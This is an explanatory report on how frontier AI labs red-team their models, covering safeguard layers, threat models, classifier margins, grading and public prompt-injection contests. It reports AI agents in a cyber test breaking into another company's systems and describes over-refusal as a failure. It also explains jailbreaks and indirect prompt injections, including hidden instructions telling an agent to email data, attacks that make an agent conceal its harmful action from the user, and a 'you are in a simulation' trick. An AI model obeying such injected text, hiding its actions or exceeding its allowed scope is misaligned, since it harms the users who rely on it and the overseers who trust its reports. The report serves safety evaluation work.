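# How frontier AI labs run red teaming, from training checkpoints to jailbreaks found after launch

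## What red teaming is and where it fits in a model's development

Red teaming means attacking an AI model, or the safeguards around it, to help the people who defend it. The attackers may be company staff, outside specialists or other AI models. They try to make the model do something it should refuse to do, such as help with a cyberattack or leak private data, and report how they did it so that the developer can act before someone malicious finds the same method. Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, now red-team a model during training, before release, and for as long as the product is available.

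The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, defined red teaming in *What is Red Teaming?* (2023) as any structured probing of AI systems and products for harmful capabilities, harmful outputs or threats to infrastructure. That definition covers nearly all safety testing. A narrower definition that distinguishes red teaming from capability evaluation and benchmark testing is more useful to anyone who has to judge the work.

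### How it differs from other tests

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do without its safeguards. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra before its launch in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, SecureBio ran its capability tests with the production filters switched off. Some of the tests used a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training that attempts whatever the tester asks. Testing such a version shows what would be at stake if the safeguards failed. Red teaming then measures how hard an attacker has to work to get at the same capabilities in a version that should withhold them.

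The two answers can differ widely. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. (OpenAI suspects that Astra had seen some old flaws in training, which would inflate the score.) *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's set of adversarial cyber tests, a measure of how well one safeguard protects that capability from misuse.

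Labs also use "red teaming" to describe tests of what a model is capable of. In 2023 Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts on what it called "frontier threats red teaming". It taught the experts how to get past the model's refusals, but mostly it wanted to learn whether the model knew enough to help someone cause biological harm. When a lab reports that it red-teamed a model, it is worth checking whether it tested the model's safeguards or its capabilities.

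A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a standard way of scoring the answers. The Frontier Model Forum stresses in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* that benchmarks allow comparison over time and across models, and that anyone should be able to repeat them. A real attacker, however, will try something else after a refusal. OpenAI tested Astra with a fixed list of hostile prompts that attacking models had written. In another test, the attacking models could read each answer and change their approach over several turns.

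The prompts on the fixed list came from red teaming, and the list became a benchmark when OpenAI froze it. Microsoft did much the same with its chatbot Bing Chat, using examples from red teaming as starting points for larger measurement sets. But a frozen list can produce misleading scores. OpenAI cautions that its older models score badly on the Astra list partly because the attackers aimed those prompts at earlier models, so the scores don't reflect how the older models handle ordinary traffic.

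### How a model is made, and where testers attack it

A frontier model's development begins with pretraining, in which the developer repeatedly adjusts a neural network to get better at predicting what comes next in an enormous body of text. This gives the model broad knowledge but doesn't train it to behave safely, so at this stage it may ignore instructions or answer a dangerous question as readily as a harmless one.

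Post-training turns the raw model into something people can use. In its report on safeguards, the Frontier Model Forum describes the usual mix of methods. Developers first train the model to imitate good answers, including refusals. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, people or another AI system score them, and training shifts the model towards the kinds of answers that scored well. Reinforcement learning also trains reasoning models like Astra to work through a problem at length before answering.

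Throughout training, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints or snapshots, which testers can attack like a finished one. The results may not hold for the released version. A checkpoint from before most of the refusal training may be vulnerable to attacks that fail against the product, and later training can introduce a weakness that an earlier checkpoint did not have.

Employees usually start using the model before the public does, increasingly as an agent that writes and runs code on company systems. Such an agent can do damage even without a malicious user, which is one reason OpenAI now withholds models of Astra's class from its own staff until they pass a set of tests. Red teamers then test the release candidate, the version the lab intends to launch, with its safeguards in place. After launch, the target is the live product, which anyone with an account can attack.

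### The layers an attacker meets

Refusal training is the innermost safeguard because it is built into the model itself. The Forum acknowledges that it changes the model's surface behavior but leaves the underlying ability in place. A model that refuses a plain request may still comply when an attacker rephrases it, breaks it into steps or places it in another context.

Classifiers are smaller AI systems that check the requests going into the main model or the answers coming out, and block those that look dangerous. Some are language models given a short instruction to look for harmful content, and others are trained for this one job. The kind that needs the least computation, called a probe, uses the numbers that the main model computes internally, and can sometimes detect a problem when the text looks innocent. OpenAI uses probes with Astra. If the internal pattern suggests that a harmful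 answer is coming, the system stops sending text to the user while a second check runs.

OpenAI uses account controls to apply stricter refusals to accounts it considers risky and looser ones to approved defenders. When asked to write proof-of-concept exploits (demonstrations that an attacker could use a given flaw), Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks under ordinary access and 92% under Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access programme for security work. Someone who steals a Daybreak Blue account therefore bypasses much of the defence, and OpenAI plans for the possibility that trusted users' accounts will be compromised.

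In the last layer, automated systems and human reviewers search past activity for things that no single message would reveal, such as a harmful project split into harmless-looking pieces. They can then ban the account. For biological weapons in particular, OpenAI relies on making repeated misuse harder. It hypothesizes that an attacker would need tailored help many times, so it worries less about one answer that gets past one layer than about an attacker who can keep coming back. The hypothesis seems plausible for a novice in a laboratory, but it would be a poor assumption wherever a single answer is enough to cause harm.

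Testers can attack the model alone, with outer layers such as classifiers turned off, or the whole system as a customer would use it. OpenAI states that its published jailbreak scores for Astra come from the model alone and cover only one layer. Such scores don't measure how well the classifiers work, and a bad one doesn't mean that a customer could have obtained the harmful answer.

Nor can a reader work out the strength of the system by multiplying the layers together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that refusal training fails against one attack in ten and that the classifier misses one in ten. The share of attacks that beats both is

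P(both fail) = P(model fails) × P(classifier misses, given that the model failed).

If the two failures are independent, an attack gets past both layers 1 time in 100. If every disguise that fools the model also fools the classifier, the rate is 1 in 10, and the classifier adds no protection against these attacks. Only a test with both layers running can measure how often attacks that fool the model also fool the classifier. OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers to make shared failures rarer.

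Testing each layer separately is still useful because it shows which part failed and developers can do it earlier. Microsoft tested GPT-4 both on its own and as part of a product. First, more than 20 of its specialists did open-ended testing of the raw model and drew up a list of risks. Then more than 50 attacked Bing Chat, the product Microsoft was building on GPT-4, in weekly rounds with the safeguards in place. The second group had the first group's list and still found new risks. Microsoft did not publish how many, but its conclusion that many risks depend on the application around the model is hard to dispute.

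### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Most attacks in this field go by one of two names. A bakery's chat assistant, for example, might be required never to give out the recipe for the shop's famous cake.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards and obtains help it should refuse. For example, a customer asks an assistant for a cake recipe it is supposed to keep secret, and the assistant declines. The customer then asks for a play scene in which a baker teaches an apprentice to make the cake, and the assistant writes the scene with every quantity correct.

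If the same trick with the play also yields the bread recipe, the icing and everything else in the shop's book, it is a universal jailbreak, which is one technique that unblocks a whole class of forbidden requests. Labs worry about this far more than about a single leaked answer, because a serious project needs many answers and a universal jailbreak saves the attacker from inventing a new trick for each. OpenAI therefore prioritizes broadly reusable attacks, though it also tracks narrow ones that unlock an important step.

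Prompt injection means giving an AI system instructions intended to override those of the people it works for. For example, the bakery's manager asks the assistant to summarise a supplier's web page. The page contains a line in tiny print telling any AI system that reads it to email the recipe book to the supplier. If the assistant obeys, the injection has worked, and the victim is the manager, who asked for nothing improper. OpenAI calls this form indirect. In the direct form, a user types the overriding instruction into the chat, and the same message can also be a jailbreak. Indirect injection matters more as models take on work as agents, because an agent reads a lot of text that its user didn't write and may be able to send email or spend money.

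### How the practice developed

The term "red teaming" comes from war games, in which a red team plays the enemy. Computer security specialists adopted it for exercises in which hired attackers imitate a realistic opponent and try to break into an organisation's systems, and AI developers borrowed the idea from them. Two large studies of red teaming for language models appeared in 2022. DeepMind's *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* used one model to attack another, while Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* relied on human attackers.

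In August 2022, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to attack GPT-4. The 41 researchers and professionals came from fields including nuclear risk, law and healthcare, and they tested early versions of the model as well as versions with safeguards still in development. Their findings, which OpenAI (2023) summarised for the UK's AI Safety Summit, look modest now. GPT-4 could shorten research on dangerous weapons, in some cases by several hours compared with a search engine, but access to the model alone was not enough to build one. It could explain some software flaws but was bad at exploiting them. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit to which OpenAI had given early access, found early versions ineffective at copying themselves and gathering resources without help. By July 2023, many leading companies had committed to red teaming and model evaluation, according to the UK government's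 guide to emerging safety practices.

OpenAI acknowledged in the same 2023 statement that there are limits to what anyone can learn in a lab, and that it would have to keep looking for abuse after release. Testing has also spread into training. For GPT-4o, OpenAI (2024) used weaknesses found in earlier checkpoints to build tests for later ones. Its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) reports that more than 100 outside red teamers, working in 45 languages, had access over several months to snapshots of the model from different stages of training.

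GPT-4's testers also saw early versions, but the reason for giving testers access to unfinished models has changed. In 2022, an early version was a preview of the product, and testers were thinking of harm that the product's users would cause. By 2026, the unfinished model could itself be dangerous. That summer, AI agents taking one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The UK's AI Security Institute observed in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge during development. OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, proposing that developers should need structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.

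The table sets out the stages in order. Labs differ in the details, and the boundaries between stages can blur.

| Stage | Target | Attackers | Decision that the result feeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| During training | Checkpoints, including helpful-only versions | Internal testers, attacking models, some outside experts | Whether to continue the run, and what to change in later training |
| Before internal use | A trained model that staff will use as an agent | Internal testers, often with automated tests that tempt the model to misbehave | Whether employees may use it, and under what restrictions |
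| Before release | The release candidate, as a bare model and with all safeguards running | Internal red team, attacking models, outside firms and specialists | Whether to launch, with which safeguards and for which users |
| After launch | The live product | The public, bounty hunters, researchers and real criminals, besides the lab's own testers | What to fix and how fast, and which accounts to ban |

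## Deciding what to attack and what counts as a failure

Before the first attack at each of these stages, the team has to decide and write down who the imagined attacker is, which answers would count as violations, and which version of the model to test. Mistakes in these decisions are hard to spot later, because the results look just as precise when the test answers the wrong question.

### The threat model

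A threat model describes who might misuse the AI, what they want, and what skill, money and access they have. In its report on cyber risks, the Frontier Model Forum suggests that planners start from the worst plausible outcomes and then trace the steps an attacker would have to complete. They can take these outcomes from past disasters such as the NotPetya malware attack. For each step, they ask whether an AI's help would make much difference. Most of the testing should focus on the steps where most attackers fail today, known as bottlenecks.

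Suppose the planners choose as their attacker a criminal with little technical training who wants to extort money from a hospital and has an ordinary paid account and a few free weekends. The testers should then use an ordinary account and try the jailbreaks that circulate in public. They should worry most about complete, working programs, because this attacker couldn't finish a partial one. An intelligence service, by contrast, may need only a partial solution to one hard problem and would gain nothing from an explanation of the basics.

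Labs have mostly planned for less skilled attackers. Amazon's threshold for dangerous cyber capability, for example, covers help given to a moderately skilled person, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of offensive cyber work. Microsoft's highest level does mention expert, well-resourced attackers, but the Forum acknowledges that the companies' frameworks generally leave them out, even though they may be able to do the most harm. A red team that copies its assumed attacker from the company's framework will leave them out too.

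The threat model also needs a baseline. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, frames the question as what risk a model adds beyond the tools an actor already has. Planners therefore have to list those tools, including search engines and models that anyone can download.

Finally, the testers must be at least as well equipped as the attacker they are imitating. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) requires this in its model evaluation, where threat-modelling experts write the harmful requests and the red team has at least the resources of the expected novice attacker. If the testers get two days and a real attacker has two months, the testers' failure to break in is weak evidence that the attacker would fail too.

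### Which answers count as violations

People who defend computers ask for much the same things as people who attack them, so "don't help with hacking" is not a usable policy. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what happens without a clear line. The researchers wrote two requests to search a company's cloud storage for files that seem to hold passwords, copy the files elsewhere, and erase the logs. The requests differed only in their opening words, but three frontier models refused one and complied with the other.

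Their remedy is to ignore what users say about their intentions and rate the substance of the request. Experts judge how much of an attack the model would be carrying out, how much harm the attack could do, how much expertise the answer would take, how much it would help a defender, and how often legitimate users make such requests. Each company then uses the ratings to set its own rule for which requests to allow. One very strict rule allows only requests with low offensive risk and at least moderate defensive benefit.

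A list of forbidden topics can't capture these distinctions. Linder and colleagues compared a request about making a program start automatically on Windows with a near-identical one about a Cisco network device. Standard catalogues of attack techniques put both in one class, but the experts rated the Cisco request as riskier, more technically demanding and less common among legitimate users.

Anthropic has published an unusually detailed policy of this kind for Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that only selected partners can use, so Fable relies heavily on its classifiers. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories.

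| Category | Examples | What Anthropic wants the classifiers to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware; sabotaging a water plant through its control system | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a client's network to test its security; turning a software flaw into a working attack | Block, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Listing a company's publicly reachable servers; finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but still block a large fraction |
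| Benign use | Fixing a known flaw; taking malware apart to see how it works | Allow, with some false alarms |

A prohibited activity can still have honest uses. Defenders regularly practise evading antivirus software, for example, but Anthropic blocks help with it because it offers attackers far more than it offers defenders. In the high-risk category, honest and criminal requests can be identically worded. They differ in whether the network's owner has agreed, which a classifier given only the text has no good way to check.

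The rule on finding software flaws is the hardest to apply. Anthropic wants to block Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find, but let it find the rest. The boundary therefore moves whenever a competitor releases a better model, so an answer that counted as a violation in June may be acceptable by December. Graders have to give the same code to other models and see what they find, because the transcript alone can't settle the case.

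Anthropic also lists what these classifiers aren't meant to catch, including scams without malware, cheating in games and getting past captchas. Separate classifiers cover some of these. Tricking Claude into revealing its system prompt, the standing instructions that Anthropic gives it, doesn't count as a failure because Anthropic publishes those instructions. Such a list keeps testers from spending time on findings that nobody will act on.

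### The safety margin and its cost

A classifier can block harmless requests or let harmful ones through, and the developer has to choose which mistake it prefers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls these requests the safety margin. It made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and blocked still more after the model's recall.

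The margin catches badly disguised attacks and keeps small jailbreaks harmless, because an attacker who gets slightly past the point where blocking begins obtains something Anthropic would have preferred to allow anyway. Red teamers therefore need to track both the point where the classifier should start blocking and the point where answers become dangerous. An attack that passes only the first has beaten the classifier without obtaining anything of much use. Counting it together with a working exploit makes the safeguards look worse than they are.

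The price falls on legitimate users. If p is the share of requests that are harmful, r the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches and f the share of legitimate requests that it blocks by mistake, then

legitimate requests blocked per harmful request stopped = f × (1 − p) / (r × p).

Take an invented service that receives 1,000,000 cybersecurity requests a day, of which 1 in 1,000 is harmful.

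| | Narrow margin | Wide margin |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests stopped, of 1,000 | 950 (r = 95%) | 990 (r = 99%) |
| Legitimate requests blocked, of 999,000 | 19,980 (f = 2%) | 99,900 (f = 10%) |
| Legitimate requests blocked per harmful one stopped | 21 | 101 |

Widening the margin stops 40 more harmful requests a day but blocks 79,920 more legitimate ones, or about 2,000 for each additional harmful request stopped, a ratio the averages obscure. That tradeoff is not worthwhile if the 40 are requests for crude phishing pages, but it probably is if answering them would help someone shut down a power grid. The threat model therefore has to come first.

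The result also depends heavily on p, the share of requests that are harmful. If only 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, even the narrow margin blocks about 2,100 legitimate requests for each harmful one it stops. Labs can only estimate p, because a well-disguised attack looks like ordinary traffic in their logs.

These blocks affect some users more than others. The website Tech Jacks Solutions reported an early Anthropic figure that fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions triggered a block, but that average includes the many people who never ask about security. In its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, Anthropic tells users to expect high block rates on cybersecurity tasks. If false alarms are independent and occur on 2% of requests, someone who sends 50 requests a day will run into at least one block on about 64% of days.

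Anthropic passes most blocked requests to a less capable model, which it calls a fallback, so users of its apps get a weaker answer instead of none. Developers who connect to the model through their own software have to turn this on themselves.

Biology had the widest margin. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because otherwise it would have had to delay the release by weeks or months. It then rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should catch, specified in detail which benign uses to allow, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%, so many of the original blocks came from rules that Anthropic had drawn broadly to save time. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but gave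 no figure for how many more it misses than the old one.

### Scoring the request and the answer

Even with a good policy, graders need a procedure for applying it to a conversation. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes the one used at Scale AI, which red-teams models for frontier labs. Graders first read the prompt alone and score what the user asked for. They then read the answer and score how much closer it brought the user to causing harm. Graders who see both at once tend to judge the prompt by the answer, so the same prompt looks innocent with a harmless answer and malicious with a dangerous one.

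Red teamers score an answer by what the user would still have to supply. For example, a user who gets an explanation still has to write the code and find a target, while a user who gets working code only has to find a target. The answer's tone doesn't affect the score. CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism published at West Point, uses the term "hedged compliance" for answers that open with a refusal but then supply the full content, and counts them as compliance.

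Scale combines the two scores into a priority level: P0 for critical findings, P1 for high and P2 for medium. Even a little help counts as a failure when the request is plainly harmful, but the model can give more help with an innocent request before it counts as a failure. If a user asks for help checking their own code and the model provides a working attack scanner, the finding is medium. If the user has named a victim, the same scanner is a critical finding, though a single score for the answer would have rated both cases the same.

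Scale's graders score the conversation as a whole, so three partial answers that together make a working tool are treated the same as providing the tool outright. Linder and colleagues rate each request separately and admit that this can miss an attack split into harmless-looking pieces. They cite the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding tool against about thirty organisations. Scoring whole conversations is better, but it would still miss an attack spread over several accounts.

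Scale also counts refusing a legitimate request as a failure. Its testers write four prompts on the same topic and check that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises, rather than refusing or answering all of them. For port scanning, which finds the open entry points on a network, the prompts might range from a student's question about how scanners work to a request to scan a named company's network without permission.

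A practical argument also supports this. In September 2026 Scale AI tested six models on 1,849 misuse prompts. The most permissive model, which anyone can download, gave violating answers to 44% of them. Every closed frontier model did so for under 16%, and the best two for under 1%. Oathout and colleagues conclude that a frontier model that refuses to explain a port scanner protects no one, since the attacker will ask a more permissive model. That seems right for port scanners, but it doesn't hold for an ability that only the frontier model has. Anthropic's rule on hard-to-find flaws is meant for that case.

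Good tests of over-refusal need requests from real defenders, because invented ones tend to be too tidy. Scale Labs used 2,390 interactions from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where students asked for help with tasks that often look like attacks on the surface, such as scanning their own systems for weaknesses and taking apart attackers' tools.

### Which version to attack

Whether to test a helpful-only model, the bare model with its refusal training or the full system depends on the decision the test should inform. A team that wants to know whether the model could help the hospital extortionist at all should use the helpful-only version. The people who train refusals need the bare model, because the full system's classifiers would hide flaws in that training. For a launch decision, the Frontier Model Forum advises red teaming the system as users will get it.

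Outside researchers who have no helpful-only version sometimes make one by removing the refusals from a downloadable model. CTC Sentinel warns that this can damage the model's performance, so a poor result may reflect that damage more than the original model's abilities.

Testers of a full system have to record which model replied. When one of Fable's classifiers blocks a request about offensive hacking, Claude Opus 4.8 may answer instead, and a careless tester could report that answer as a failure of Fable 5. The classifiers also check files, search results and anything else the model reads, so typed prompts alone test only part of the defence. Oathout and colleagues recommend testing the model as a coding agent that can write and run programs, because attackers use it that way.

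Comparisons between companies raise the same issue. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which launched a safety index, describes testing closed models through their makers' services and open-weight models locally, without classifiers. This fairly represents what a determined person can get, since anyone who downloads a model can leave out the classifier, but the ranking is not a comparison of refusal training.

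### How the planning goes wrong

Vague definitions are the most common problem. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes a red-teaming exercise based on a risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency. Participants found 139 new ways around safeguards, but some of the framework's categories were reportedly too loosely defined to be useful. Detailed definitions reduce disagreement but don't eliminate it. The experts who worked with Linder and colleagues differed only slightly on how much of an attack a request would accomplish. They were much less consistent about how often legitimate users would make the request, because each relied on experience from their own workplaces. Linder and colleagues suggest measuring that frequency from real data instead, and recommend having several people label each request. A team can try this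 on a small scale by giving twenty borderline transcripts to two graders and rewriting the policy wherever they disagree. Grading errors can also distort the final numbers.

A precise policy can still omit a harm, because company staff and security experts tend to list the harms they know. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), which draws on 26 interviews and three public red-teaming events, argues for involving the public in deciding what counts as problematic behaviour. Wider consultation will still miss some harms, so testers need some time for open-ended attacks and a way to add what they find to the policy.

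Narrow scope misleads readers most, because a model can score very well on the part that the team tested. In its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI found that safeguards vary greatly by company and by type of risk, with some well hardened and others quick and cheap to break. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* shows a smaller difference within one model, GPT-6.2 Astra, where a single attempt broke the safeguards 1.4% of the time for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological ones. Artificial Analysis deliberately limits its index to harms that almost everyone condemns, and lists privacy, deception and bias among the areas left for later. A buyer who sees only the overall score could easily assume that it covers them.

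Labs concentrate their heaviest safeguards on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested requests for help with more conventional attacks. Its investigators posed as users of Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, and asked two of the systems for help with a car bomb and two for help with a physical attack on the electricity grid (GAO, *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*, 2026). Each system at some point refused, removed information or suspended the account, so the developers had anticipated such requests. The investigators got past these safeguards with common techniques and had a viable plan from each system in under 12 hours. They ran the test only once per system (ABC News, *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards*,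 2026), and the companies say they have since strengthened their safeguards. The test was too small to rank the four systems, but a low jailbreak rate for biological weapons would not have predicted its result.

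## Using people as attackers

Frontier labs also attack their models by hand, as GAO's investigators did, but with more people and more documentation. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI does this with outside testers, from recruiting them to creating automated tests from the results.

### Choosing the testers

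A company's own staff usually attack a model first. They can test models that the company won't yet show to outsiders, and later testers can start from what they find. Staff also draw up the first list of areas to test, because they have seen the early evaluation results. Each area should have its own threat model. The company uses the list to decide which outsiders to invite. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it needed people who understood misinformation and bias in pictures.

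In 2023 OpenAI set up the Red Teaming Network, a standing pool of outside experts, instead of recruiting new ones before each big launch. OpenAI (2023) invited applicants from 26 fields, including chemistry, child safety, finance and linguistics, and didn't require experience with AI. A member might work as little as five hours a year. Five hours is long enough for a chemist to judge whether some answers are dangerous, but probably too short to find a way past several layers of safeguards.

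Professional jailbreakers, who work alone or for firms such as Scale AI and Gray Swan, are skilled at getting past a model's refusals but may know little chemistry. Without chemists, they can end up with alarming answers that nobody on the team can assess. Chemists on their own may never get past the first refusal. Someone also has to coordinate the two groups. OpenAI's job advert for a *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* seeks an expert in biological and chemical risks to shape test plans and guide internal and external testers.

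Ahmad and colleagues hope that outsiders will reduce conflicts of interest, real or perceived. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers to pay all its outside assessors and never ties payment to their results. But its contracts leave it with a good deal of control. Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish, to protect confidential information and check the facts. Its sample contract treats even an assessor's own findings as confidential if they come from an unreleased model. Several assessors have published reports under these terms, but a lack of public complaints from outside testers is weak evidence that they had none.

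### Briefing, access and records

The briefing describes the model, its known limits and its safeguards, as far as the lab is willing to share them. It also explains which risks to look for and how to write up the results. OpenAI gives open-ended instructions when it wants to discover new risks. When it wants to test known ones, it assigns each tester a subject, an imagined attacker and a format for the findings.

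Loose instructions encourage testers to invent their own attacks, but some areas go untested. In an early Anthropic study, the instructions didn't mention malicious code, and no tester tried to get any from the models, which had learned some programming. With enough time, a lab can start with loose instructions, check what nobody tried, and assign those areas in a second round.

Access also involves a tradeoff, because the versions that testers can reach early differ most from the product.

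| Version | What testers can learn from it | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Early snapshot without safeguards | Which abilities are emerging, in time to influence later training | Hard to use, and may understate what the finished model can do |
| Partly protected model | Whether refusals work | Differs from the product in how safe it is |
| Model with most safeguards, before launch | How well the layers work together | May lack account bans and other enforcement |
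| Live product | How the whole system performs | Users already have it |

The interface influences what testers try. Testers with API access can send many prompts automatically. Those using the ordinary product see what a customer would, and the chat window encourages them to explore. OpenAI has also built pages that show several answers side by side with set questions about each. These pages produce tidier data but steer testers towards narrower tasks.

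For each finding, testers typically record the full prompt and answer, or the whole conversation, along with the type of harm, a risk rating and the reasons for that rating. The reasons matter because whoever later decides what to do about the finding may not share the tester's expertise. Failed attempts belong in the record too, because they are needed to work out how hard the model was to break.

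### From findings to repeatable tests

Reviewers first check whether an existing policy covers each finding and, if so, whether the model's answer violates it. If no policy applies, the company has to write one or change how it wants the model to behave. For example, GPT-4o's testers found that the model sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice. This could help a fraudster, but it was also a product fault, since the assistant was supposed to use one of its preset voices. OpenAI built safeguards against it and a test that detects when the voice differs from the preset.

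Ahmad and colleagues want to turn as many findings as possible into automated tests, because a manual campaign is slow and expensive and its results become outdated as the product changes. With DALL-E 3, testers found weaknesses in areas such as self-harm imagery and misleading pictures. OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts modeled on theirs. ChatGPT's language model processed users' requests before they reached the image generator, so a GPT-4 classifier checked whether that model refused each bad request or rewrote it into something acceptable.

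This turns a few hours of human work into a test that OpenAI can run on every later version. But the generated prompts are variations on what somebody has already thought of, so the test's quality depends heavily on the seeds.

### The first large study

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes red teaming by paid crowdworkers on a larger scale than anyone had published before. Anthropic hired 324 US workers, mostly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and asked them to get an AI assistant to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". They produced 38,961 attacks. At each turn, a worker saw two answers and picked the more harmful one. Showing two answers gave workers two chances per turn to catch a harmful one, and their choices gave Anthropic labelled pairs for training. At the end, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4.

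The workers didn't know which of four types of model they were attacking. The first was a plain language model given one example conversation to imitate. The second was given 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. The third produced 16 answers and showed the two that a scoring model rated least harmful, a method called rejection sampling. Anthropic trained the fourth with reinforcement learning, using the same scoring model to rate its answers. Each type came in versions with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network.

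Models that used rejection sampling were the hardest to break, partly because they dodged questions. The 14 examples made almost no difference, although Anthropic's earlier tests with fixed prompts had found them effective. This is probably because fixed prompts don't adapt to a model's replies, as human attackers do.

The best-known result is that models trained with reinforcement learning became harder to attack as they got larger, while the other types did not. That trend appears in the scoring model's ratings, which these models had been trained to raise. Ganguli and colleagues saw no clear trend with size in the attackers' own ratings. The finding may well be right, but the study supports it less firmly than the usual summary implies.

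People also disagreed about what had worked. Three reviewers reread 500 attacks on each of two large models and rated their success. Ganguli and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Kappa is 1 when raters agree perfectly, and 0.5 when they agree 75% of the time but would agree 50% of the time by chance. On the five-point scale, kappa between the reviewers and the original attacker was only 0.32. Reducing the scale to success or failure raised it to 0.49, and leaving out the attacker's own rating raised it to 0.55. Attackers rated about 35% of their attempts as successful, but with agreement this low, other judges could easily have reached a different figure.

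The study also showed that a crowd can produce repetitive attacks and miss some types entirely. About 50 workers made roughly 80% of the attacks. Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations, so working faster raised their hourly earnings, and some reused a template that asked for insults about one group after another. Anthropic staff, testing informally, found that the model trained with reinforcement learning would produce offensive material if they asked it to play a nasty character. That type of attack did not appear among the crowd's nearly 39,000 attempts.

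### Public contests

Public contests also involve many people, but anyone can enter, and they pay for successful attacks. Gray Swan runs most of the large ones. Some contests include models that their makers haven't released, according to the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week contest that Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute and several labs. CAISI, the AI centre at NIST, helped to analyse the data. In each of the contest's 41 scenarios, an AI agent did an ordinary job, such as sorting email or fixing code, and read some text that the contestant controlled. The contestant had to write text that made the agent do a particular harmful thing, such as marking an important deadline email as read so that the user would miss it.

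The agent's final message also had to hide what it had done. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the message revealed that action.

The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times (3.2%). Attacks succeeded against every model, from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes against each model accumulated at a roughly steady rate, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas, even against the strongest models.

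The success rate depends heavily on how the organisers counted attempts. Contestants could try an attack, look at the answer and submit the attack for judging only if it seemed promising. They submitted 67,634 attacks, and dividing successes by submissions would give a rate of 12.8%, four times the published one.

Neither figure estimates how often attackers compromise real agents. Contestants saw the whole conversation and knew which action to trigger, which a real attacker usually wouldn't. But they couldn't send a follow-up, and the organisers had switched off extended reasoning for most of the models. The comparison between models is more reliable. Each contestant saw the models under random code names, so nobody could target a famous one, and most models faced a similar number of attackers.

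To test how well attacks transfer between models, the organisers reran 2,679 successful ones on all 13 models. The 44 that originally succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of those that originally succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B, a much weaker model that anyone can download, worked on Opus. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes the same asymmetry. Teams defending a weaker model should therefore worry about attacks developed against stronger ones, and testers who practise only on weak models learn little about attacking strong ones.

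Forty-four attacks is a small sample, and contestants could adapt a trick from one model to the next, which inflates the overlap. Many attacks also failed when the organisers reran them on the model they had originally broken. Even so, some techniques worked across many scenarios and models. One contestant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that told the agent it was inside a simulation, and together these worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

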